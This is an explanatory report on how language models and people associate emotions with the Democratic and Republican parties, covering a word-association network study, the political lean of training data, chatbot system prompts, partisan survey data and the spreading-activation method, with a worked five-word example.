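# Emotional associations with Democrats and Republicans in language models and people, and the political neutrality of chatbots

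## Emotions, parties and language models: the background

A large language model is a computer program that has learned from an enormous amount of text to predict what comes next in a passage. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Grok run on these models. People wrote most of the text, and some of it concerns politics, so a model also learns links between the names of the two main American parties and words for emotions such as anger, fear, trust and joy. Do models link emotions to the parties as people do, and do those links make a chatbot partisan?

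Abramski, Rossetti and Stella (2025), in *A word association network methodology for evaluating implicit biases in LLMs*, compared the words that people and three models gave in reply to cue words, and found that the patterns differ between people and models, sometimes in direction. Whether a chatbot is partisan is harder to judge, because it depends on how one defines neutrality and on what the chatbot writes to its users, which can differ from the underlying model's associations.

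### How a model comes by its associations

In pretraining, one of the stages of training, a language model learns to predict the next piece of a text. *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a research summary from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, explains that some internal representation of anger helps with this, because an angry customer writes a different message from a satisfied one. The same reasoning should also apply to political parties. If writers often follow a party's name with words of alarm, a model that has learned to expect alarm there will predict their sentences more accurately.

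Next, in post-training, developers fine-tune the model, which means they continue training it on a much smaller body of text, typically sample conversations and pairs of better and worse answers, until it behaves as a helpful assistant. They cannot specify how the assistant should behave in every situation, and Anthropic thinks the model may fill the gaps with what it learned about people in pretraining. Fine-tuning can also counteract what the model learned in pretraining. Abramski and colleagues raise the possibility that a developer who trains a model not to disparage some group will overcorrect.

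Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, sampled documents from the training data of three openly documented models, OLMo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia, and used other language models to classify them as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. About 5% of the pretraining documents leaned left or right. Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in every data set, by at least 1.7 to 1, and by 6.3 to 1 in the data for the first step of OLMo 3's post-training.

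The team then scored both the documents and the models on eight policy issues, including migration, social welfare and environmental protection. The two sets of scores had an average correlation of 0.88, where 1 is a perfect correlation. In OLMo 3, the only one of the three models with data for every training stage, the stances already leaned the same way after pretraining, and post-training did not change their direction.

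This is fairly good evidence that political leanings enter early, though weaker than the correlation of 0.88 suggests. Each correlation is based on only eight points, the one for Pythia is not statistically significant, and Ceron and colleagues did not alter the training text to test whether a model's leanings would change. They also measured policy positions rather than emotions, and the two can differ. A body of text can contain mostly support for generous welfare and still express a lot of exasperation with Democrats.

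### From the model to the chatbot

The public usually uses language models through deployed chatbots. A deployed chatbot combines a model with a system prompt (instructions the company places before every conversation), filters, and often web search and a memory of earlier chats. According to Anthropic's documentation page *System prompts*, the prompt in the Claude apps encourages the model, among other things, to discuss topics factually and objectively. Anthropic's updates to that prompt do not apply to the API, which programmers use to reach the model directly.

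The published prompt is also only part of the instructions the model receives. When Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about these systems, asked Claude in 2026 about a rule missing from the published text, Claude listed further blocks of instructions for memory, past chats, web search and citations. A model's account of its own instructions is weak evidence on its own, but Anthropic's page describes the published text as one version of the core prompt, used in some chats.

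Such instructions can greatly affect a chatbot's political answers. In July 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's company, changed the system prompt of its chatbot Grok to tell it to assume that viewpoints from the media are biased. *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reported the complaints that followed. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* described the newspaper's analysis of how the answers changed. On July 8 Grok answered that there are "potentially infinite" genders; by July 11, with new instructions not to trust mainstream media blindly, it answered that there are two. A researcher who tests a model through its programming interface may therefore be testing something rather different from what voters use. Researchers need separate evidence for a model's associations with a party, what it writes about the party, and the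 answers a chatbot's users receive.

### Eight emotions in four pairs

In their study of emotion words, Abramski and colleagues used the eight primary emotions proposed by the psychologist Robert Plutchik: anger, anticipation, disgust, fear, joy, sadness, surprise and trust. In 1980 Plutchik called trust "acceptance", as his New York Sun obituary, *Robert Plutchik, Definer of Animal Emotions*, shows. His theory arranges the eight around a cone, with similar emotions next to each other and opposites across from each other. Height represents intensity, and mixtures fill the spaces between neighbors, as in Macmillan's textbook figure *A model of primary emotions*. Wikipedia's *Robert Plutchik* lists the opposites as joy and sadness, trust and disgust, anger and fear, and surprise and anticipation.

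The pairs are less alike than they look in the diagram. Joy and sadness, like trust and disgust, pair a pleasant emotion with an unpleasant one. Anger and fear are both unpleasant, and their opposition makes more sense in terms of action. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (Goldenberg and Gross, 2026) describes anger as moving a person to confront and fear as moving a person to flee. Surprise and anticipation can each be welcome or unwelcome. Abramski and colleagues expect opposed emotions to attach to opposite parties, which is plausible for joy and sadness but much less so for anger and fear, because many voters presumably direct both at the same party.

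Researchers also dispute whether any emotions are basic. Mohammad (2021), in *Ethics Sheet for Automatic Emotion Recognition and Sentiment Analysis*, points out that researchers have discredited or called into question much of the theory of basic emotions, including the idea that each has its own universal facial expression. Mohammad still sees a use for categories like joy and fear in work on language, because people talk about their emotions in those terms and most languages have words for them. That seems enough to justify using the eight categories to sort the vocabulary around a party's name, even if they are not the elements of the human mind.

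### How Americans feel about the parties

Political scientists distinguish ideological polarization, which is disagreement over policy, from affective polarization, which is partisans' dislike and distrust of the other party. Bankert and Zingher (2026) describe affective polarization as "growing distrust, contempt, and even hatred between opposing partisans". It can grow while opinions on policy stay roughly the same. *Fear and Loathing in American Politics* (2024), a review essay, argues that American party leaders moved toward the extremes while the typical partisan voter stayed near the center on most issues, though some scholars see more movement among voters.

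The usual measure of feelings toward the parties is the "feeling thermometer" of the American National Election Study, a long-running survey. Respondents rate each party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). In interviews, partisans' average rating of the opposite party was 48 in 1978, 31 in 2016 and 26 in 2024, according to Good Authority's *Americans' views of the opposite party have declined even further* (2025). People who fill in the survey without an interviewer give ratings 6 to 8 points lower. Ratings of one's own party have hardly changed since the mid-1970s. Partisans have also become more likely to worry about a son or daughter marrying someone from the other party, from fewer than one in ten in the early 1960s to more than a quarter some 45 years later.

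A feeling thermometer gives only one number, though, and describing an emotional pattern takes several. Good Authority cautions against reading hatred into the ratings, because respondents rate only warmth and favor. *Beyond Valence*, a paper on affective polarization in the Netherlands, Britain and the United States, gives a practical reason to distinguish emotions: anger can fuel protest, whereas sadness may lead people to disengage. A cold rating could reflect either. Bankert and Zingher also find that people can be attached to their own party without being hostile to the other, whichever measures are used.

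Democrats and Republicans rate each other about equally low. Any single "human" pattern of emotion toward the parties therefore averages over people with opposite feelings, and it depends on the mix of people in the sample.

### Four meanings of an emotion toward a party

The phrase "anger toward Republicans" sounds clear enough, but studies of language can attach an emotion to a party in at least four ways. An example sentence for each:

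- The party evokes an emotion in someone: "The Republican plan frightens me."
- Someone attributes an emotion to the party's supporters: "Democrats are furious about the ruling."
- An emotion word occurs near the party's name: "The Republican senator met grieving families after the flood."
- A text about the party has an emotional tone: "Once again the Democrats have sold this town down the river."

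A program that counts neighboring words would record a link between Republicans and grief in the sentence about the flood, even though nobody in it is sad about Republicans. The sentence about the town is unmistakably angry but contains no word for an emotion. Mohammad draws very similar distinctions among the tasks set for emotion-detecting software, and adds that many systems detect only how emotional the language is, even when their makers wanted to know something else.

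The hardest meanings to separate are the speaker's own emotion and the emotion the speaker sees in others. In an essay for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, Luca Versteegen describes interviews with German voters of the radical right, who tended to present their own side as joyful, proud or benevolently worried, and their opponents as angry, sad, anxious or indifferent. He interviewed only 27 people and does not claim to know whether others talk the same way. An American who replies "angry" to the word "Republican" could likewise be describing the temper of Republicans, or could be angry at them, and a reader can't tell which from the word alone.

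The ambiguity is greater for models. Abramski and colleagues write of emotions "felt" toward a party by both people and models, but for models the word can only be figurative. The measurements require only that a model produce some words more readily than others after a party's name, and a model can learn to do that from the writing of people who did have feelings.

Anthropic's researchers found internal representations of 171 emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5, but Anthropic states that this does not show whether the model experiences anything. Goldenberg and Gross would say, more modestly, that the system has learned to represent emotional concepts. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) adds that a model can represent fear while attributing it to someone else, such as a user or a character in a story. This distinction is also relevant to the emotions that models associate with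 parties.

### Implicit and explicit attitudes

The study by Abramski and colleagues draws on a distinction in psychology between explicit attitudes, which people report when asked, and implicit ones, which researchers infer from behavior. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Implicit Bias* (2015) gives the example of Frank, who sincerely believes that women and men are equally suited to careers but tends to hire men over equally qualified women.

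The best-known measure of such attitudes is the Implicit Association Test, in which a person sorts words or pictures to the left or right as quickly as possible. In one block, "female" shares a side with "family" and "male" shares a side with "career"; in another, the pairings switch. The score compares the person's speed and errors under the two arrangements. Researchers take faster sorting with fewer mistakes under the first arrangement as evidence that the person associates women more strongly with family than with careers.

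Shanto Iyengar and Sean Westwood built a version for the American parties in 2015. More than two thirds of Democrats and of Republicans showed a bias in favor of their own party. *Fear and Loathing in American Politics* reports a gap of 0.50 between the two groups on the test's scale, compared with 0.18 between racial groups on a test about race.

Psychologists still disagree over whether implicit measures such as this test measure unconscious attitudes, habits of thought or something about the situation, and over how well a score predicts a person's behavior. Implicit measures correlate only weakly with explicit ones, at about 0.2 to 0.25 in the reviews that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites.

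The distinction appeals to people who study models because a model may answer direct questions evenhandedly and still have lopsided associations. But the parallel with people is loose, because Frank's behavior contradicts a sincere belief, and we need not assume that a model has one. For models, it is safest to use "implicit" to describe the method, in which the researcher collects associations without asking the model to judge the parties.

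Abramski and colleagues concede that for language models, too, it is uncertain how far associations of the kind they collected predict behavior in real settings. They acknowledge earlier studies in which biases in a model's internal representations did not always correlate with biases in its performance on practical tasks. But they argue that associations collected by prompting, as theirs were, have predicted such behavior better than measurements of a model's internals have.

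## Choosing the people to compare with

To compare a model's associations with people's, a researcher has to choose which people to use. The choice hardly matters for most words, because almost any group of English speakers will link "dog" to "cat", but the result for party names depends heavily on the group's mix of Democrats and Republicans.

### The volunteers behind the human data

Abramski and colleagues took their human associations from the Small World of Words, an online project that asks volunteers for the first three words that come to mind in response to a cue word. The project collected its English data from 2011 to 2018, recruiting through social media, e-mail and university websites. It accepted anyone fluent in English but used only answers from people aged 16 and over.

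Of the roughly 88,700 volunteers, 62% were women, and the average age was 36. Half were native speakers of American English, and another 29% were British, Canadian or Australian speakers. The volunteers were unusually well educated. The project began asking about education in 2013 and has answers for 40% of them, of whom 81% had at least a bachelor's degree and 37% had a master's. The volunteers' party allegiance is unknown.

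Their education offers a hint about their politics. In the Fox News Voter Analysis of the 2024 election, a survey of about 120,000 people, Kamala Harris won 53% of college graduates and 61% of people with postgraduate study, but 46% of those with some college and 39% of those with a high school education or less. If the American volunteers had the education levels above and voted as their education groups did in 2024, about 55% of their two-party vote would have gone to Harris. This estimate is very rough because it uses votes from a later election and ignores whatever else sets apart people who find a word game through a university website.

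Many of the other volunteers may not have taken the cues to mean American parties. In Britain or Australia, a republican is often someone who wants to abolish the monarchy, and a democrat can be anyone who believes in democracy. Abramski and colleagues warn that words with several senses can distort their results, giving "black" and "white" as examples, and that the sample reflects a Western outlook. They do not list the volunteers' unknown party allegiance as a limitation.

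Chance could also skew the comparison. The project kept the answers of 100 people for each cue, and each person saw only 14 to 18 of about 12,000 cues, so the people who answered any two cues were almost entirely different. If half of all the volunteers were Democrats, two random groups of 100 would differ by 7 percentage points or more in their share of Democrats about a third of the time. Abramski and colleagues build a network from the answers to all the cues, which should reduce this problem, but the answers to a party's name are still among its closest links in that network.

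### What national surveys ask

National surveys record which party people support, but they include questions about only a few emotions, and those questions are not always about feelings toward the parties. The clearest figures on fear come from Pew Research Center's *How do the political parties make you feel?* (2016). In that survey, 55% of Democrats said the Republican Party made them afraid, and 49% of Republicans said the same of the Democratic Party. Similar shares, 47% of Democrats and 46% of Republicans, were angry at the other party. Very few people were afraid of or angry at their own party.

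The American National Election Study (ANES), which runs the feeling thermometer, has mostly asked about emotions toward things other than the parties. Steiger, Reyna and colleagues point out in *Contempt of Congress* (2019) that in 2012 and 2016 it asked whether the presidential candidates made people feel proud, hopeful, afraid or angry (or disgusted, in 2016), but did not ask this about the parties. The list of 2024 questions (ANES, 2025) has nine emotions in the pre-election interview, including fear, anger, pride and worry, all about how things are going in the country.

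Feelings about candidates can partly substitute for feelings about parties. *Emotions and Affective Polarization* found in ANES data from 2008–2009 that partisans who were anxious about the other side's candidate tended to be more polarized in their feelings about the parties. But a candidate can frighten people more than the party does. Political Wire's *Trump Evokes More Anger and Fear* (2024) summarized an AP-NORC poll in which Democrats were more likely to be fearful or angry about another Trump term than Republicans were about Joe Biden staying in office. The same difference may not hold for how Democrats and Republicans feel about each other's parties.

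The most promising ANES questions for studying word associations may be the open ones, which ask people to say in their own words what they like and dislike about each party. According to the page for ANES's *2024 Time Series Study*, the pre-election survey reached 5,521 people, most of them newly recruited from a sample of addresses, and a redacted file of the open answers is available. A researcher could count emotion words in those answers separately for Democrats and Republicans. However, the answers would be thought-out opinions rather than the first words that come to mind, and asking what people dislike will draw out complaints.

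Pew's newer figures come from *A Year Ahead of the Midterms, Americans’ Dim Views of Both Parties* (Shepard, Cerda and colleagues, 2025). Pew surveyed 3,445 adults, recruited at random from home addresses, in September 2025 and weighted their answers to match the population on party, education, past vote and other characteristics. The table gives the percentage who said each party made them feel a given emotion. "Democrats" and "Republicans" include independents who lean toward that party.

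| Emotion | Democrats, about the Democratic Party | Democrats, about the Republican Party | Republicans, about the Democratic Party | Republicans, about the Republican Party | All adults, about the Democratic Party | All adults, about the Republican Party |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frustrated | 67 | 89 | 86 | 40 | 75 | 64 |
| Angry | 30 | 81 | 70 | 19 | 50 | 49 |
| Hopeful | 50 | 6 | 8 | 69 | 28 | 36 |
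| Proud | 29 | 5 | 4 | 52 | 16 | 27 |

These figures are hard to compare with those from 2016. The earlier percentages leave out leaners, and anger at the other party rose so steeply, from under half to between 70% and 81%, that a change in how Pew asked the question may explain part of the rise. The four emotions include only one of Plutchik's eight, anger. Fear, disgust, sadness and trust are among those missing.

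### How the mix of people changes the result

Pew's 2016 figures on fear are enough to show how a sample's makeup can produce an emotional profile. Assume that nobody fears their own party, which is close to the truth, and leave out independents. If *p* is the proportion of Democrats in the sample, then 55*p* percent of the sample fears the Republican Party and 49(1 − *p*) percent fears the Democratic Party. The gap between them, in percentage points, is

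55*p* − 49(1 − *p*) = 104*p* − 49.

| Democrats in the sample | Afraid of the Republican Party | Afraid of the Democratic Party | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 16.5% | 34.3% | −17.8 points |
| 50% | 27.5% | 24.5% | 3.0 points |
| 55% | 30.3% | 22.1% | 8.2 points |
| 70% | 38.5% | 14.7% | 23.8 points |

Only the share of Democrats changes from one row to the next; people's feelings stay the same. Each extra percentage point of Democrats adds about one point to the gap, which reverses when Democrats make up less than 47% of the sample. A researcher who recruited 70% Democrats would find that people fear Republicans far more than they fear Democrats, but nearly all of that finding would come from the recruiting. In the balanced sample, only the difference between 55% and 49% remains.

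Balancing the parties does not completely solve the problem, because fear also rises with political engagement. Pew Research Center found that 70% of highly engaged Democrats were afraid of the Republican Party, compared with 46% of Democrats who did not vote regularly or were not registered. The corresponding figures for Republicans' fear of the Democratic Party were 62% and 37%. If a sample were half highly engaged Democrats and half Republicans from the least engaged group, 35% of it would be afraid of the Republican Party and 18.5% of the Democratic Party, a gap of 16.5 points.

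Pooling can also hide strong feelings, because the opposite feelings of Democrats and Republicans cancel out. In the 2025 figures, Democrats and Republicans were each 51 points more likely to be angry at the other party than at their own, but among all adults, 50% were angry at the Democratic Party and 49% at the Republican Party.

In the study of word associations, Abramski and colleagues found that volunteers associated anger, disgust, fear and sadness more strongly with Republicans than with Democrats, and they write that this fits the evidence of affective polarization in the United States. But polarization alone would not produce this difference. If two camps of equal size loathed each other equally, they would be extremely polarized, but their pooled associations would not lean against either party. A lean against Republicans means that either more of the party's opponents took part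 or its opponents felt more strongly, and the Small World of Words data cannot separate these explanations.

Even in a representative sample, the pooled emotional profile of each party can change within a few years. In September 2021, under a Democratic president, more adults were frustrated with the Republican Party (68%) than with the Democratic Party (64%), and more felt hopeful about the Democrats (39% against 31%) and proud of them (25% against 21%). Shepard and colleagues found that all three differences had reversed by September 2025. The volunteers gave their word associations under Barack Obama and in the first two years of Donald Trump's first term, whereas the models date from 2024, so part of any difference between the volunteers and the models could be due to the years between them.

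### Do both sides feel equally strongly?

Evidence is mixed on whether Democrats and Republicans have equally strong feelings about each other. If they do, a researcher could at least correct a pooled profile for the number of people from each party.

Steiger and colleagues ran two surveys on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid online tasks, with 120 people in early 2014 and 329 in May 2015. Participants rated how much anger, contempt, disgust, fear and happiness they felt toward Democratic and Republican members of Congress. Each emotion's name came with a photograph of a matching facial expression, to help people tell contempt, anger and disgust apart. The researchers left out moderates and compared each person's ratings of their own side's politicians with their ratings of the other side's.

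Liberals and conservatives both felt much more negative toward the other side than toward their own. In the first survey, only contempt showed a larger gap among liberals than among conservatives. In the second, the gap was larger among liberals for anger, contempt, disgust and happiness, but not significantly larger for fear. These differences between liberals and conservatives were small. For anger, contempt and disgust in the second survey, the gap between own side and other side had an effect size of 0.36 to 0.40, and the difference in that gap between liberals and conservatives had an effect size of 0.04.

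A larger gap does not necessarily mean more hostility toward opponents. In the second survey, liberals felt about as much contempt and disgust for Republican politicians as conservatives felt for Democratic ones. Liberals' gap was larger because they felt less of both toward politicians on their own side.

Steiger and colleagues suggest that political conditions at the time may explain some of this. Republicans held the House during the first survey and both chambers during the second, and many people blamed them for the 2013 government shutdown. Mechanical Turk workers also lean left, although controlling for how far participants felt from each party's politicians barely changed the results. Two earlier studies, one American and one Dutch, had found that the left and right felt about equally negative toward their opponents. But they combined several emotions into one score, which could have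 hidden differences in individual emotions.

Results from other surveys vary by year and emotion. In Pew's 2016 survey, fear was somewhat more common among Democrats, but anger was about equal. The 2024 thermometer ratings that Good Authority reported were equally unfavorable on both sides. In Pew's 2025 survey, Democrats were more often angry at the other party, but subtracting anger at respondents' own party removes the difference. Republicans distinguished more sharply between the parties on frustration, hope and pride. For hope, the gap between the parties was 61 points among Republicans and 44 among Democrats.

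The reason is that Democrats had become unhappy with their own party. Of those who were frustrated with it, 41% complained that it was not fighting hard enough against Trump, which does not suggest sympathy for Republicans. AP-NORC polls reported by Fox News (2026) show the same disappointment. The share of Democrats who viewed their party favorably fell from 85% in September 2024 to 67% in October 2025, and was 70% in early 2026. *Election 2024 Report* found that Democrats felt about 5% colder toward fellow Democrats after the 2024 election, while Republicans felt about 5% warmer toward Democrats.

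Anger also seems to depend on which party holds power. WIBC (2026) reported a poll in which Democrats were more than five times as likely as Republicans to say they were angry with Washington. In 2022, Republicans had been more than four times as likely as Democrats to say so. Researchers probably can't correct old data with a fixed ratio between the two sides' emotions, so they need to measure each side's feelings at the time of the comparison.

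### Three possible benchmarks

Pooled volunteers, such as those of the Small World of Words, are useful for comparison because they did the same task as the models, with the same cues and the same number of repetitions. Researchers can use their data to test whether a model's associations resemble those of a large group of English-speaking volunteers, but not whether the model resembles the American public or is closer to Democrats or to Republicans.

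A national sample weighted to match the population can show how the public as a whole felt about the parties at a given date. But respondents to surveys such as Pew's answer direct questions about emotions the researchers chose. Implicit and explicit measures correlate only weakly in people, so a percentage from Pew is not the human equivalent of a model's word associations. Giving a national sample a word-association task instead would produce a representative average, but it would still combine people with opposite feelings.

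Researchers can give the model's task to Democrats and Republicans and analyze each group separately. This shows whether the model associates emotions with the parties as Democrats do, as Republicans do, or as neither group does, which is probably what most readers want to know. Researchers can also ask the model to answer as a supporter of each party, then compare its answers with those of the party's actual supporters. Separate results for each party's supporters reveal little about people who support neither party, and they do not show which pattern a model ought to have.

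There is still a reasonable case for a single pooled figure. The Aging Lexicon, a research website, describes the Small World of Words as a way to get an average representation of how words are associated in people's minds. Researchers want that average for most words, and a model that has learned from many people's writing also gives answers that don't belong to any one person. Pooling also takes less work, because an association network needs answers to thousands of cues, and collecting a complete set from each party's supporters would be a very large undertaking.

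Still, reporting the supporters of each party separately is the better default, because researchers and readers can later combine the two profiles with any weights, for example to match the electorate, but can't split a pooled profile by party if the volunteers never stated one. To limit the cost, a first study could collect new answers only for the two party names and the words most closely linked to them. It could use existing data for the remaining vocabulary, since there is little reason to expect Democrats and Republicans to differ much in their responses to words such as "dog".

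Such a study should ask for nationality as well as party, give both party names to comparable groups, and publish the dates and the number of people on each side. It should also state whether "supporters" includes independents who lean toward a party. In Pew's 2016 survey, 13% of Democrats were frustrated with the Democratic Party, compared with 36% of independents who leaned Democratic.

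## Computing an emotional profile from word associations

After choosing the people, a researcher has to give the model the same task and turn both sets of replies into numbers. Abramski and colleagues built a network of words from the replies, simulated the effect of hearing "democrat" or "republican" on that network, and measured how much of the effect reached words for each emotion. Several choices in this process can change the profile, and some are easy to miss in the finished chart.

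### Collecting the models' replies

The models' replies come from the LLM World of Words, a data set that Abramski, Improta and colleagues (2025) describe in *The “LLM World of Words” English free association norms*. They copied the Small World of Words task, giving the same cues to three models: mistral-7b, llama3.1-8b and claude-3-5-haiku-latest. The first two have about 7 and 8 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts in training), which was small even in 2024. The third name seems to refer to whichever version of Claude 3.5 Haiku was current, so it doesn't identify the exact model.

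The team prompted the model to write the first three words it associated with the cue, keep them short and add nothing else. The prompt included one example, the cue "sea" with the replies "water, beach, sun". The team ran it 100 times for each cue to match the number of volunteers.

They then cleaned the human and model replies in the same way, putting everything in lower case, changing British spellings to American ones and plural nouns to singular ones, and deleting replies that repeated the cue. Merging the variants reduced the number of cues from 12,282 to 11,545. The cleaning also turns "Democrats" into "democrat", which is convenient, but it merges "Republican", the party member, with "republican", the opponent of a monarchy.

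Running a model 100 times is quite different from asking 100 people, because the prompt is identical each time and the replies to a cue differ only because the model picks its words partly at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At a low temperature, the model nearly always gives its most likely reply. *Modeling the Human Lexicon under Temperature Variations* (Rodriguez, Candito and Huyghe, 2026) notes that the temperature used for the LLM World of Words was neither reported nor supplied on request. The paper's own trials suggested that it was probably not the usual default of 1.

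Rodriguez and colleagues repeated the task with 490 cues at four temperatures, using Mistral, Llama and a larger model, Qwen2.5, with 32 billion parameters. Higher temperatures made the replies more varied but less typical of people. Variety also depended on the model. People gave 30 different first replies to "beach". At a temperature of 1, Mistral produced 17 and Llama 4, while Qwen produced only "sand", the reply given by 47% of people.

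This could easily affect a party's emotional profile. If a model gives the same three replies to "republican" 100 times, only three links lead out from that cue, and the profile depends heavily on which three they are. In the LLM World of Words, Haiku comes closest to this behavior. Across all cues it gave 15,275 different replies, compared with 41,369 from Mistral, 105,367 from Llama3 and 116,640 from people. Some of the variety is noise, though. Mistral often replied "input" or "output", which are words from the prompt.

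### Turning the replies into a network

Each word is a point in the network, and a link joins each cue to each of its replies. The link's weight is the number of times that reply came up, so if "cat" was the reply to "dog" 20 times, the link has a weight of 20. Abramski and colleagues then ignore the link's direction and keep the larger of the two counts. If "dog" was also the reply to "cat" 25 times, the weight becomes 25.

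Ignoring direction simplifies the later calculation but makes each link ambiguous. A link between "republican" and "angry" could come from people who saw "republican" and thought of "angry", or from people who saw "angry" and thought of "republican".

The team filters each network in three ways. They keep only words in WordNet, a large database of English vocabulary, which removes most nonsense. They delete links with a weight of 1, since only one person or one run of the model produced them. Finally, they keep the largest group of words that all connect to each other, directly or through other words.

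| Network | Words before filtering | Links before filtering | Words after filtering | Links after filtering | Average links per word after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 116,640 | 1,164,026 | 24,308 | 317,344 | 26 |
| Mistral | 42,073 | 417,697 | 20,339 | 199,103 | 20 |
| Llama3 | 105,777 | 770,458 | 38,987 | 546,866 | 28 |
| Haiku | 17,679 | 77,698 | 15,596 | 64,599 | 8 |

The filters remove 73% of the links in the human network but only 17% of those in Haiku's. Removing one-off replies makes sense for catching typing errors and flukes, but it also removes sincere, unusual reactions to a party, which are much more common among people than in Haiku's replies.

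The filtered networks are quite different. Among the words that the human network shares with Mistral's, only 23% of all the links appear in both networks. The figure is 13% for Llama3 and 15% for Haiku.

### How activation spreads

The next step uses a theory from psychology. According to the theory, hearing a word activates it in memory, and the activation spreads to related words. This explains why people recognize "nurse" as a word faster after seeing "doctor" than after seeing "doctrine", an effect called semantic priming.

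Abramski and colleagues simulate this with a free software package. Its author, Siew (2019), in *spreadr*, treats activation as a fixed quantity that moves around the network. A researcher puts some of it on one word, the prime. At each step, every word keeps part of its activation and passes the rest to its neighbors. In the party study each word keeps half, the package's default, and divides the other half among its neighbors in proportion to the weights of the links:

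*A*(*t* + 1, *j*) = ½ *A*(*t*, *j*) + ½ Σ *A*(*t*, *i*) × *w*(*i*, *j*) / *s*(*i*)

Here *A*(*t*, *j*) is the activation on word *j* after *t* steps, *w*(*i*, *j*) is the weight of the link between words *i* and *j*, and *s*(*i*) is the total weight of word *i*'s links. The sum covers every word *i* linked to *j*. Siew gives the formula for unweighted links, where each neighbor gets an equal share.

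Abramski and colleagues give the prime as many units of activation as there are words in the network, which is 24,308 for people and 15,596 for Haiku. This difference does not distort the comparison, because doubling the starting activation doubles every final level, and a later step divides by the total. The number of steps in the simulation is twice the network's diameter, which is the number of links on the shortest route between the two words farthest apart. A word's activation level is the amount of activation it holds at the end.

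An activation level has a simple interpretation as a probability. Imagine a walker who starts on the prime. At each step the walker stays put with probability ½, and otherwise follows one of the word's links, choosing heavier links more often in proportion to their weight. Mathematicians call this a lazy random walk. To be on word *j* after the next step, the walker must either be there already and stay, or be on a neighboring word *i* and take the link to *j*. If *P*(*t*, *j*) is the probability that the walker is on *j* after *t* steps, then

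*P*(*t* + 1, *j*) = ½ *P*(*t*, *j*) + ½ Σ *P*(*t*, *i*) × *w*(*i*, *j*) / *s*(*i*).

This is the same rule as the one for activation. At the start, the prime holds all *N* units of activation and the walker is on it with probability 1, so the activation on every word equals *N* times the walker's probability of being there. Since the same rule updates both, this stays true at every later step:

final activation level of a target = *N* × probability that the walker is on the target.

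If "anger" has a higher activation level from "republican" than from "democrat", a random walk through the network is more likely to end on "anger" when it starts from "republican" than when it starts from "democrat". Siew notes that spreading activation gives similar results to a very large number of random walks and takes much less computing time.

### A network of five words

A tiny made-up network shows how the numbers arise. It has five links:

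- democrat–politics, with a weight of 6
- republican–politics, with a weight of 6
- democrat–hope, with a weight of 2
- republican–anger, with a weight of 2
- politics–anger, with a weight of 2

The total link weights are 8 for "democrat", 8 for "republican", 14 for "politics", 4 for "anger" and 2 for "hope". The prime starts with 100 units of activation, every word keeps half of its activation at each step, and none is lost. These settings are common; *Lexical retrieval in fluent and nonfluent aphasia*, a study of people with language disorders, used them too.

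In the first step from "democrat", 50 units stay there and 50 move on. "Politics" gets six eighths of the 50 that move, or 37.5, and "hope" gets two eighths, or 12.5.

In the second step, "democrat" keeps 25 and sends 18.75 to "politics" and 6.25 to "hope". "Politics" keeps 18.75 and divides the other 18.75 among its three neighbors: about 8.04 each to "democrat" and "republican", and 2.68 to "anger". "Hope" keeps 6.25 and returns 6.25 to "democrat", its only neighbor.

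When activation starts at "republican", the first step puts 37.5 on "politics" and 12.5 on "anger". In the second step, "anger" keeps 6.25 of its own activation and receives 6.25 from "republican" and 2.68 from "politics", for a total of 15.18. No activation reaches "hope" in these two steps because it is three links from "republican".

| Word | From "democrat", after 1 step | From "democrat", after 2 steps | From "republican", after 1 step | From "republican", after 2 steps |
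|---|---|---|---|---|
| democrat | 50.0 | 39.3 | 0.0 | 8.0 |
| republican | 0.0 | 8.0 | 50.0 | 36.2 |
| politics | 37.5 | 37.5 | 37.5 | 40.6 |
| hope | 12.5 | 12.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| anger | 0.0 | 2.7 | 12.5 | 15.2 |

The random walk gives the same answer. The walker can get from "democrat" to "anger" in two steps only by going through "politics". The probability of taking that route is (½ × 6/8) × (½ × 2/14), or about 0.027. Multiplying by 100 gives 2.7.

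Nobody in this example replied "anger" to "democrat". "Anger" receives 2.7 units only because Democrats are linked to politics and politics is linked to anger. Abramski and colleagues want to capture such indirect associations, which can be informative. But they also mean that a party can be associated with an emotion because of related words, including the other party's name. Over more steps, some of the activation from "democrat" reaches "anger" through "republican".

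The number of steps matters for the same reason. The diameter of this network is 3, so the rule of twice the diameter would require six steps. After six steps, "anger" holds 8.9 units when the prime is "democrat" and 12.8 when it is "republican", while "hope" holds 7.9 and 3.7. The gaps are in the same direction as before but much smaller. If the simulation ran forever, "anger" would hold 11.1 units and "hope" 5.6 whichever party was the prime, in proportion to their total link weights. Siew calls the choice of such settings somewhat arbitrary and advises checking that the pattern holds across a range of them.

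### The words that stand for each emotion

Abramski and colleagues use nearly 1,000 target words for each of Plutchik's eight emotions, because a single word such as "anger" would be a poor measure of a whole emotion. The words come from the NRC Emotion Lexicon, which lists words with the emotions people associate with them. Mohammad and Turney made the lexicon at Canada's National Research Council and explain how in *Crowdsourcing a Word–Emotion Association Lexicon* (2013).

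They started with 10,170 terms, counting different senses of a word separately, and asked five workers on Mechanical Turk about each one. The workers first chose the word closest in meaning to the term. For "startle", the options were "automobile", "shake", "honesty" and "entertain". This question showed which sense was meant and exposed workers who didn't know the word or were clicking at random. The workers then rated how strongly the term was associated with each of the eight emotions, from not at all to strongly, and how positive and how negative it was.

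Mohammad and Turney tested two wordings of the emotion question on about 2,100 terms. Workers agreed with each other much more when asked whether a word was "associated with" an emotion than when asked whether it "evokes" the emotion, so the lexicon uses "associated with". The party study describes its targets as words that elicit certain emotions, which is slightly too strong, because a worker can associate "shouting" with anger without feeling angry when reading it.

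After discarding careless answers, Mohammad and Turney had usable ratings for 8,883 terms from about 2,200 workers. Around 300 of these workers supplied more than 33,000 of the 38,726 completed questionnaires, so the lexicon depends mainly on this smaller group. The total cost was about $2,100.

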